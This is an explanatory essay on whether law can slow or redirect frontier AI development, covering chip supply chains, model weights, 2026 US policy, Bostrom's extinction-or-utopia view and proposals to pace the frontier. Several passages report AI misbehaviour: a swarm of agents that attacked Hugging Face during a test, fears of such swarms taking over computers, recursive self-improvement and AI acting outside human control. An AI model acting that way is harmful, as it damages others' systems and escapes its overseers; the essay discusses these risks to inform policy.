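# Whether regulation can slow or redirect AI development before capabilities spread

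## What regulation would have to do, and by when

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules that governments place, or could place, on companies that build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies build frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 analysis from the think tank Center for American Progress, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, with other American firms such as Meta and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also working on frontier models.

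Because only a few companies have the most capable AI systems, officials can write to them, inspect their data centers and question their staff. They could not do that with every person who holds a copy of a model. Whether law can slow or redirect AI therefore depends partly on how long only a few companies have the most capable systems.

### From chips to weights

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose starting values are random. The developer gathers text, code and images and cuts them into small units called tokens (for text, roughly a word or part of a word). The model, running on computer chips, predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This first phase, pre-training, runs through trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further on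 worked examples, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results. The result is a file of weights, which someone must load onto chips to use.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the special memory and lithography machines those factories need. He adds that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers.

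Training a model takes far more of this hardware than running one copy. Barnett gives 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips) for training a frontier model, and a single cluster of a few GPUs for running it. Engineers' rule of thumb is that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, while running it takes about 2 × N operations per token. Training therefore takes about as much computing as running the model over 3 × D tokens.

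Some illustrative numbers help. Suppose that D is 10 trillion and that one server with eight chips can run the model at 3,000 tokens a second. That server would need more than 300 years to do the computing that training requires. A developer who wants the model in three months needs about 1,270 such servers working together, or some 10,000 chips. A user who wants answers from the finished model needs one server. (Serving millions of customers at once takes many servers, but a thief or a hostile government may want only one copy.)

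Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary portable drive. A regulator who wants to prevent a capability can look for a huge, expensive cluster before training ends, but afterwards has to look for a file that is much easier to hide.

Barnett cautions that the contrast reflects how AI is currently built and could weaken. Developers already get better results from some models by letting them run longer on each problem, which shifts part of the computing from training to use. A model good enough at AI research could also speed up the search for better methods just by running, without a large training run that inspectors could find.

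### The stages of spread

A capability spreads from its first developer to rivals, to customers and finally to anyone able to run a copy. At first, only the developer's own staff and software use the model. It is easiest to control at this stage, because one company holds it in known buildings and on known chips, and few people have access to the weights, but a regulator has to know that the model exists. A law that takes effect only at release misses this period, which some American bills now try to cover. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model even inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill. An order to delete a model would still be hard to check. Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves many copies and saved checkpoints across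 many chips, and that nobody has yet found a way to prove to an outsider that all of them are gone.

The next stage is limited release, in which chosen customers can use the model but the weights stay on servers the developer controls. A regulator can influence who gets access and when the model is released more widely. The White House did both in June 2026, when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened a limited preview on June 26. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

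With public access, anyone with an account can send the model questions, but the developer can still switch it off. At 5:21 pm on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban extended to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for every user that evening because it saw no other way to comply. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. A government can therefore recall a model that the public already uses as long as the weights have not left the developer's servers, though users keep what they have already learned or copied from the model's answers.

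Rivals can train on those answers. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the replies, which transfers part of the stronger model's ability without copying its weights. Rivals can also rebuild a capability from published research with their own chips and data. In either case, restrictions on the first developer no longer contain the capability. The regulator can tell that developer to police its accounts more closely, or can try to limit the rival's supply of chips. If the rival works under another government, the regulator may be able to do little else without an agreement with that government.

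The last stage is the loss of control over the weights, through publication or theft. Barnett thinks that authorities might still halt the spread if only a limited group has the weights, though they would struggle to verify that nobody had copied them again. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model that runs on a small cluster, he considers it effectively impossible to stop them from using it. Much smaller models already run on personal machines. In November 2026, Willison wrote about running one with 27 billion parameters on his laptop. At that point, a regulator can only police how people use the model, regulate the large hosting companies, and support defenses against whatever the model makes easier.

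Models do not always pass through these stages in order. If a company publishes a model's weights on release day, the model goes straight to the last stage. A thief can also take a model that its developer has never announced. This is why the FRONTIER Act classifies unauthorized access to weights as a "critical safety incident", in the same category as loss of control (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

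### Slowing, redirecting and regulating use

Regulation slows AI development if it makes a given level of capability arrive later than it otherwise would, and redirects it if it changes which capabilities, safeguards or uses developers work on, whether or not the overall pace changes. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, could do both. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let the government's AI testing center limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require a specified level of human oversight. The oversight requirement could also slow development, because a company that had to keep people in charge of its AI research would very probably work more slowly. Barnett argues that a state needs largely the same means of monitoring chips and training runs whether it wants to steer AI, slow it or halt it.

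Slowing or redirecting AI development is different from regulating how AI is used. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) separates rules on how people apply AI within a country, in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, from rules on the research and large-scale training that produce the next generation of models. Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former US energy official, considers the first kind feasible and already underway. He complains that using the phrase "regulating AI" for both makes the second kind, which he thinks is far harder, seem more feasible than it is. The complaint is fair even if one rejects his pessimism, because a ban on automated hiring decisions can work perfectly without changing when the next frontier model arrives.

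Release falls awkwardly between development and use. A draft federal statute by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who served briefly in the Trump administration, treats release, like design, training and evaluation, as a matter for the developer, and leaves uses and deployments to the states. But delaying a release does not necessarily slow development. The twelve days between the GPT-5.6 preview and its clearance delayed public access to a capability that OpenAI already had. Such delays could slow later models if they cut a company's revenue or frightened its investors, and they give rivals less time to copy the model. Anyone claiming these indirect effects would need to show that they occurred.

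Governments have seven main instruments:

- Disclosure rules make developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.
- Audits send outside examiners to check whether a developer does what it has promised.
- Prior approval forbids the training or release of a model until an authority consents.
- Compute limits attach a duty or a ban to training runs above a set amount of computing.
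- Export controls forbid or license the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to foreign buyers.
- Liability makes developers pay for harm that their models cause.
- Treaties commit several states to the same limits and to some means of checking on one another.

The June directive extended export controls, the fifth of these, from hardware to a finished model. The Commerce Department has more often applied them to chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centers abroad.

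### Two clocks

A rule can slow or redirect a capability only if it becomes binding before the capability has spread too far for that type of rule to work. The time this takes includes drafting, passage, detailed rulemaking and any grace period before duties begin.

The deadline for regulation depends on the instrument. A compute limit has to take effect before the training run, and a release permit requirement before the release. A duty to guard the model's weights is useful until somebody steals or publishes them. A developer can be held liable years later, but by then liability can influence only what that developer and others do next.

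The time a measure takes to come into force varies even more. The June directive took effect within hours because the Commerce Department relied on powers it already claimed. New statutes are slower. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set 180-day deadlines for three sets of detailed rules. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028.

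An emergency power can stop a product overnight, but acting that fast also has drawbacks, and such a power is a poor way to direct what an industry builds over the next three years. Anthropic said that the letter it received in June gave no specific details of the security concern, and that a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards should not be grounds for a recall. Within a week, four House members from both parties had asked the department what legal authority, evidence and criteria it had used (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

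Each new level of capability sets a new deadline for regulation, so a law that arrives too late for the models of 2026 may be in time for those of 2029. Some rules also give regulators more time, since better protection of weights delays theft and limits on chip sales may delay imitation. Estimates of how fast capabilities spread differ widely, and Barnett warns that no clear signal marks the point of no return, so a government could learn only afterward that it had run out of time.

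### December 2026

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires a frontier developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump in June, set up a voluntary review that gives the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI has made this a licensing requirement in practice, and a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) calls for a statute to replace it. Six companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord. On December 3 they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of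 AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Binding duties exist mainly in the states. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey, lists a California disclosure law already in force and a New York one due in January. Three serious bills are before Congress, where Democrats take over both chambers next month, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final law would contain. The federal testing center has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models that same month, and Zvi's *AI #195* listed them in a single week's newsletter.

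There are four recurring views on what law can still do. The first is that the long-run future will be either extinction or utopia, and regulation matters only insofar as it changes which one happens. The second, held by Barnett among others, is that governments can restrain development itself if they act while the chips are still easy to find. The third is that law has some power over what developers build and how carefully, but very little over when. The fourth, which Koonin argues most strongly, is that rules on development come too late and apply only within a country's borders, so a country that restricts its own companies mostly gives the lead to others.

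## The view that the future ends in extinction or utopia

According to the first of the four views, humanity's present condition cannot last. Civilization will eventually either die out or become so advanced and secure that nothing can destroy it.

People who hold this view sometimes describe the two outcomes as attractors, which are states that a system tends toward and does not leave unaided. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side, and rolls back after a nudge. Two valleys with a ridge between them give a system two attractors, because a marble ends up in one valley or the other depending on the slope where it starts. Mathematicians call all the starting points that lead to an attractor its basin, and the ridge is the boundary between the two basins. A marble could in principle balance on the ridge, but the slightest disturbance would send it down one side.

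### From Bostrom's papers to the balance beam

Most of the reasoning goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It sorts such disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", a very advanced civilization achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, for example because a tyrant or a badly programmed machine controls it. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization slowly and irreversibly loses the things that people value. Only a bang is extinction in the ordinary sense, so even the earliest version of the view included outcomes other than extinction and utopia.

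Bostrom's 2002 paper also rules out trial and error as a way of managing these risks, since there would be no chance to learn from the first mistake. Regulators would therefore have to act before a disaster occurred.

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) added an argument about time, based on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Whoever pours it can choose which corner fills first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues.

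Bostrom allows that the conjecture may be false. Some technologies may be physically possible but too hard for anyone to build, and people may never get around to building others that they could. He adds that having a capability does not mean using it. If the conjecture is true, regulation can change the order in which capabilities arrive, how long each one takes and what people do with it, but it cannot permanently prevent one unless research as a whole stops.

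He then considers four broad futures: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau at or somewhat above today's level, and "posthumanity", meaning technology or wealth so advanced that the human condition has changed radically. He argues that the two middle futures become less likely the further ahead one looks. As an invented example, if civilization has a 1 percent chance each century of leaving these middle futures for extinction or posthumanity, the chance that it is still in them after 100 centuries is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. After 500 centuries, it is below 1 percent.

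This reasoning fails if the chance of leaving the middle state shrinks fast enough. If that chance is 1 percent in the first century and halves every century after, civilization has about a 98 percent chance of never reaching either extinction or posthumanity. Bostrom allows for this exception and suggests that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might produce a lasting plateau. His definition of posthumanity does not require it to be pleasant, and he notes that, unlike extinction, it might not be permanent, since an advanced civilization could fall back.

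A third paper, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), draws the clearest line between good and bad futures. It classifies existential disasters by their relation to "technological maturity", the point at which a civilization has nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as it could feasibly get. Humanity might die out before reaching that point, survive without ever reaching it, reach it in a dismal, irreparable form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. As a rule of thumb, Bostrom recommends maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids all of these. The rule sorts futures into two groups by how good they are, which does not imply that civilization tends to settle into one of two stable states.

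The view that the future ends in extinction or utopia comes from Tim Urban, who popularized Bostrom's ideas on his blog Wait But Why (2015). Urban imagines every species wobbling along a balance beam with extinction on one side and "species immortality" on the other. 99.9 percent of species have already fallen into extinction, and none has been intelligent enough to reach immortality. He thinks that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, would probably knock humanity off the beam to one side or the other.

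Urban calls both sides "attractor states" and credits Bostrom with the idea, though he cites no work there. The term does not occur in the main text of Bostrom's 2002 or 2009 paper, and the four classes of disaster in the 2013 paper do not depend on it. Bostrom may have used it elsewhere. The papers do contain the idea of a permanent outcome. In 2002, for example, Bostrom warned that near-term choices might put civilization on a track that leads inevitably to the loss of its values. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, implies something similar on his blog Cold Takes. He sees a good chance that humans as we know them will stop being the main force in world events this century, and calls the present our "last chance to shape" how that happens.

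Calling an outcome an attractor is a stronger claim than calling it permanent. A permanent outcome only has to be impossible to leave. Nearby states also lead toward an attractor, so a civilization that had begun to drift toward one would keep drifting unless something intervened.

### A worked example

A short equation shows what two attractors would imply for law. It is an invented illustration, which neither Bostrom nor Urban uses, and its numbers measure nothing real:

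dx/dt = x − x³ + u

Here x is the condition of civilization (higher is better), dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and u is the push from law. Without law, u is 0 and x does not change if it is at −1, 0 or +1. The rate is positive just above 0, so x rises to +1, and negative just below 0, so x falls to −1. The attractors are therefore −1 and +1, and 0 is the boundary between their basins.

Suppose x is −0.1, slightly on the bad side. Without a law, it slides to −1. If a law adds a push of 0.2, the speed becomes −0.1 + 0.001 + 0.2 = 0.101. Because this is positive, x rises, crosses 0 and settles near +1 (at about 1.09 while the push continues).

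If legislators apply the same push when x has already fallen to −0.3, the speed is −0.3 + 0.027 + 0.2 = −0.073, so x keeps falling. The law slows the decline, and x settles at about −0.88 instead of −1, but civilization still ends up on the bad side.

For a push of 0.2, the dividing line is at about −0.21. Without a law, x takes about 0.75 units of time to fall from −0.1 to that line, so a law of this strength has to take effect within that time. After that, only a stronger law will work. At −0.3 the push has to exceed 0.273. A push above 0.385 works from anywhere, because the lower resting state then disappears. (In this respect the equation is too generous, since no law could reverse extinction.)

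The law also has to stay in force until x passes 0. If x starts at −0.1, a push of 0.2 takes about 0.69 units of time to carry it that far. x falls back toward −1 if legislators repeal the law before then, but after that it continues to +1 without the law.

### Three ways law could act

In the example, law pushes the state of civilization in a better direction. A real rule of this kind might require a developer to fix a dangerous flaw before releasing a model, or to delay a training run until safety researchers have caught up.

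Law could instead move the boundary, so that a civilization that would have declined recovers without any further push. The equation dx/dt = (x + b)(1 − x²) models this change, where b = 0 gives the original equation without a law. If b is 0.4, the end states are still −1 and +1, but the boundary is at −0.4, so a civilization at −0.3 recovers by itself. Rules that led developers to find reliable methods of controlling AI systems might have this effect, because society could then survive mistakes that would otherwise have been fatal. Those methods would remain available even if the law were repealed, whereas a steady push shifts the boundary (to −0.21 in the earlier example) only while the law is in force.

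More ambitiously, law could create a lasting middle state. In the original equation, 0 is an unstable equilibrium, so the slightest disturbance sends x away from it. Suppose the law pushes x back toward 0 whenever it moves away, with u = −1.5x. The equation becomes dx/dt = −0.5x − x³, and x moves to 0 from every starting point. An indefinite worldwide halt to frontier AI development would be a law of this kind. The halt would have to stay in force, because 0 would become unstable again as soon as the halt lapsed.

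Bostrom is skeptical about such a halt. In his 2009 paper, he lists four difficulties: enough people would have to turn against further development, no country or underground group could remain able to continue it, the halt would have to last for tens of thousands of years, and the means of achieving it, such as worldwide surveillance or mind control, must not themselves transform the human condition. In a shorter chapter published the same year under the same title, he observes that when one country stopped its own growth in the past, others carried on and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A single world authority, which he calls a singleton, would have no such rivals. But even if a permanent halt were feasible, Bostrom would count it among the disasters, as a "crunch" in his 2002 scheme and as "permanent stagnation" in his 2013 one.

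These objections apply to a permanent halt. A ten-year pause would not have to survive for thousands of years, and it would not permanently curtail anything. In a 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom takes up the separate question of whether such a pause would do more good than harm.

### Objections to the two outcomes

Expert opinion supports the two-outcome picture less than Urban suggests. Wait But Why reports a 2013 survey in which Bostrom and a fellow philosopher, Vincent Müller, asked AI experts how human-level AI would affect humanity. On average, the experts gave a 52 percent chance to a good or extremely good outcome, 31 percent to a bad or extremely bad one and 17 percent to a roughly neutral one. Urban infers that they expected AI to matter enormously, and he guesses that the neutral share would be even smaller for superintelligence. But the two larger figures each combine mild outcomes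 with extreme ones. An expert who thought AI would make people moderately richer and healthier would have raised the 52 percent figure without believing in species immortality.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum and colleagues, 2019) describes four classes of long-run path. On a status quo trajectory, civilization remains broadly as it is into the distant future. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, a breakthrough puts it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth. One civilization could follow several of these in turn, for example by recovering from a catastrophe and later settling other planets.

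Baum and colleagues doubt that the status quo could endure, which seems to support Bostrom, but one of their main reasons is that astronomical processes will eventually change conditions on Earth. Bostrom uses an estimate of about a billion years before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Legislators could treat a state between extinction and utopia as permanent if it lasted even a small fraction of that time.

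Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the choice between utopia and catastrophe more directly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but did so over decades and left people in charge. In their account, better AI methods affect the world only after companies have turned them into products and organizations have changed how they work, and this last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. There is then no single moment at which superintelligence knocks humanity off a beam, and law has many opportunities to act. (The policy they draw from this is resilience, or preparing society to absorb shocks.)

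Their argument holds only if adoption stays slow and people keep control of the systems they adopt. Improvements in AI models do not by themselves disprove the first. The second is harder to rely on, because an AI system acting outside human control could cause harm even if hospitals and banks had not adopted it.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic, but their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, also fits poorly with the picture of a beam. They point out that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, people lose the influence that came with being needed. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep it in others. For example, a company that has replaced its staff could spend the extra profit on lobbying against rules to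 protect workers, and a government that gets its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to voters. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way even if no AI system tried to seize power.

The process reinforces itself, as movement toward an attractor does, but there is no identifiable moment when society falls into it. People might live on for a long time without any real say in what happens, which is neither extinction nor utopia. The process also poses a different problem for law, because each step could look harmless, so a rule that applies only when one model shows a dangerous capability might never take effect.

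The chapter *Endgame Philosophy* in *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of research on existential risk, objects on moral grounds that Bostrom's scheme puts genocide and planet-wide violence in a lesser category because humanity as a whole could recover from them. Bostrom did write in 2002 that calling a disaster "endurable" does not make it acceptable. Even so, someone who judged AI laws only by their effect on the final outcome would give little weight to a law that prevented millions of deaths but left humanity's long-run prospects unchanged.

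Defenders of the two-outcome view can answer much of this by looking further ahead. In his 2009 paper, Bostrom asks people who doubt that radical change will come whether they think it is impossible or just distant. Defenders can likewise read Narayanan and Kapoor as describing the next few decades and leaving the final outcome open. Gradual disempowerment looks like a slow route to the bad outcome, similar to Bostrom's "whimper" or to the dismal form of technological maturity he described in 2013. Defenders can also say that a model with two end states, though simplified, is still useful if most paths eventually lead to one or the other.

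These are reasonable answers, but they weaken the claim. If extinction, stagnation, permanent tyranny and slow loss of influence all count as the bad end state, then the claim that the future has two possible ends means little more than that it will turn out either acceptably or not, which is true of any future. And if the middle can last for centuries, the model has little bearing on what a law passed in 2027 could achieve by 2040.

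### Why two end states do not make law futile

The worked example suggests that law can make a real difference even if the end states are fixed. Near the boundary, a modest, temporary law changes the outcome permanently, whereas in a system with only one attractor its effects would eventually fade. Someone who believes in two end states therefore has more reason to care about early regulation, as long as civilization is still close enough to the boundary for the available laws to work.

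Bostrom's estimate of what is at stake strengthens this reason. In the 2013 paper he estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for the next billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. On these assumptions, which count future lives equally with present ones, even a law that reduced the risk very slightly would be worth passing. But a law that raised the risk by the same amount, for instance by handing the lead to a less careful developer, would do equally great harm. Bostrom's calculation only values a change in risk, so other evidence is needed to predict whether a particular law would raise or lower it.

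The attractor model cannot be used to predict whether a push would succeed in the real world. In the example, the strength of the push, the starting point and the position of the boundary were all invented, and changing one of them by 0.2 turned success into failure. Nobody has measured any of the three in the real world, and it is not clear what units anyone would use.

Bostrom and Urban base their claims about the power of law on other grounds. Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper that governments probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least where it needs no rare materials or large factories. He doubted permanent bans, but he thought governments could still affect how fast technologies develop and in what order. He wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

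Urban was more pessimistic. He wrote in Wait But Why that many techniques for building innovative AI needed little capital, so developers could work unmonitored "in the nooks and crannies of society". This claim about the cost of AI research matters just as much whether or not extinction and utopia are the only possible outcomes. So far it has not held for frontier models, which still take huge clusters of chips to train. It could come true if better methods greatly reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability.

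## The case that law can restrain frontier development

People who think law can restrain AI development argue first that frontier developers are few and rely on a narrow supply chain for their chips. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this supply chain gives governments significant leverage because it depends heavily on a few companies, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC.

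The other premise is that governments can solve a problem that companies cannot. A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals who will build the same model anyway, so each may keep racing even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Experts say the companies therefore want a neutral party to hold everyone to the same rules and check that they comply (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to hold back, but a government can order all the companies in its territory to slow down at once.

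Carlsmith considers restraining frontier AI development by law one of the basic functions of a state. He wants AI companies to make a safety case, a detailed argument with evidence that a system is safe, and he wants it to be at least as thorough as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A company could not legally proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear standards. He expects a determined government to deter most illegal AI research, as governments already do with research on chemical and biological weapons, though he admits that the incentives to cheat would be stronger with AI.

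Carlsmith also replies to people who rule out slowing AI altogether. If they accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down, he argues, then their plan for that situation is to die. This won't persuade someone who thinks the situation is unrealistic, and Carlsmith acknowledges that he is assuming it is realistic.

### What the advocates ask for

The mildest request came from employees of several AI developers, who published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. They warned that automated AI research could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

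An open letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI drew 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later it had 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording.

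According to a count that Zvi reproduces, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, as did 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Dean Ball, who wrote the draft statute discussed earlier and now works at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The letter is good evidence that many senior people want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it.

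Amodei has gone further, calling in June for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

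He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training methods and safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

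Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and training their own successors), and measures to pace the frontier.

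Amodei runs one of the companies that such a law would cover. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. A large company can gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford, but some of his proposals would be costly for Anthropic. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Zvi also reports that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

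The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants the government to start testing pacing methods now. It would begin aggressive pacing at about the point when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree on whether to begin aggressive pacing today.

Carlsmith's priority is "building the brakes", so that governments can restrain development if the evidence warrants it. He favors approval at each new level of capability over a single long pause, and wants research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) to continue throughout.

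Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want much more. Carlsmith describes their plan to stop advanced AI development internationally and use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can work on alignment. Soares complained that the July letter was still too soft. In comments that Zvi quotes, he described experts as split between a 2 to 20 percent chance that AI will destroy civilization and a chance above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately.

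### When two rivals would both hold back

Commentators often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose your country and a rival could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent, and otherwise your country leads the world order that follows. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival leads. If both hold back, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10 percent, and neither country dominates.

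Carlsmith puts no numbers on how good these outcomes are, so take some illustrative ones: 1 for an order that your country leads, 0.5 for one that the rival leads, 0.75 for one that neither leads and 0 for extinction. Suppose also that each country has an even chance of finishing first if both race. Your expected results are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
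| **You race** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.35 |

A country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (0.675 against 0.50) and by racing if its rival races (0.35 against 0.20). If the rival sees the game the same way, both countries holding back is stable, and so is both racing, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts that the other will turn up does better to chase a hare alone. The outcome therefore depends on how much each side trusts the other. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is more than about 46 percent likely to do the same. Inspections or a domestic law that visibly restrains a country's own companies could raise that confidence. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will defect can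 lead it to do so.

A government that sees less danger may instead face a real prisoner's dilemma. If it puts the risk at 20 percent when it builds first and 30 percent when the rival does, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 0.8, compared with 0.675 for mutual restraint. Racing is also the better choice if the rival races, so both countries race and get 0.575 each, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. Trust alone can't solve this version, and an agreement would need penalties or another way to change the payoffs.

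A government that sees no danger is even harder to persuade. If every extinction risk is set to zero, the outcome is worth 0.75 to it whether both sides race or both hold back, so even a slight loss from delay would make it refuse to sign.

Cooperation can also fail if delay achieves too little. In the original example, each side would do better to break away unless mutual restraint brings the risk below about 33 percent. Cooperation also fails if a country cares so much about leading that it values a shared order at less than about 0.56. But two countries racing could be more dangerous than one, since either project could fail catastrophically. If this raised the total risk above about 73 percent, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

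Public statements so far do not suggest that the US and Chinese governments see the game the way Carlsmith's example describes it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. But governments sometimes accept in negotiations what they reject in public, and Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps toward a hotline with China for AI incidents.

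### Four ways to pace American companies

About a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four tentative options for a domestic law. The group would start with the simplest and move toward those that are better but harder to carry out, choosing only one of the two middle options.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use their computing power only for outside customers and leave any remainder idle. Training a new frontier model would then be illegal, but companies could still earn money from existing ones. The pause would be relatively easy to enforce, because any large training run would be a violation. The group treats it as a stopgap because companies could get round it by generating training data early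 and saving it for later, and by continuing to find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

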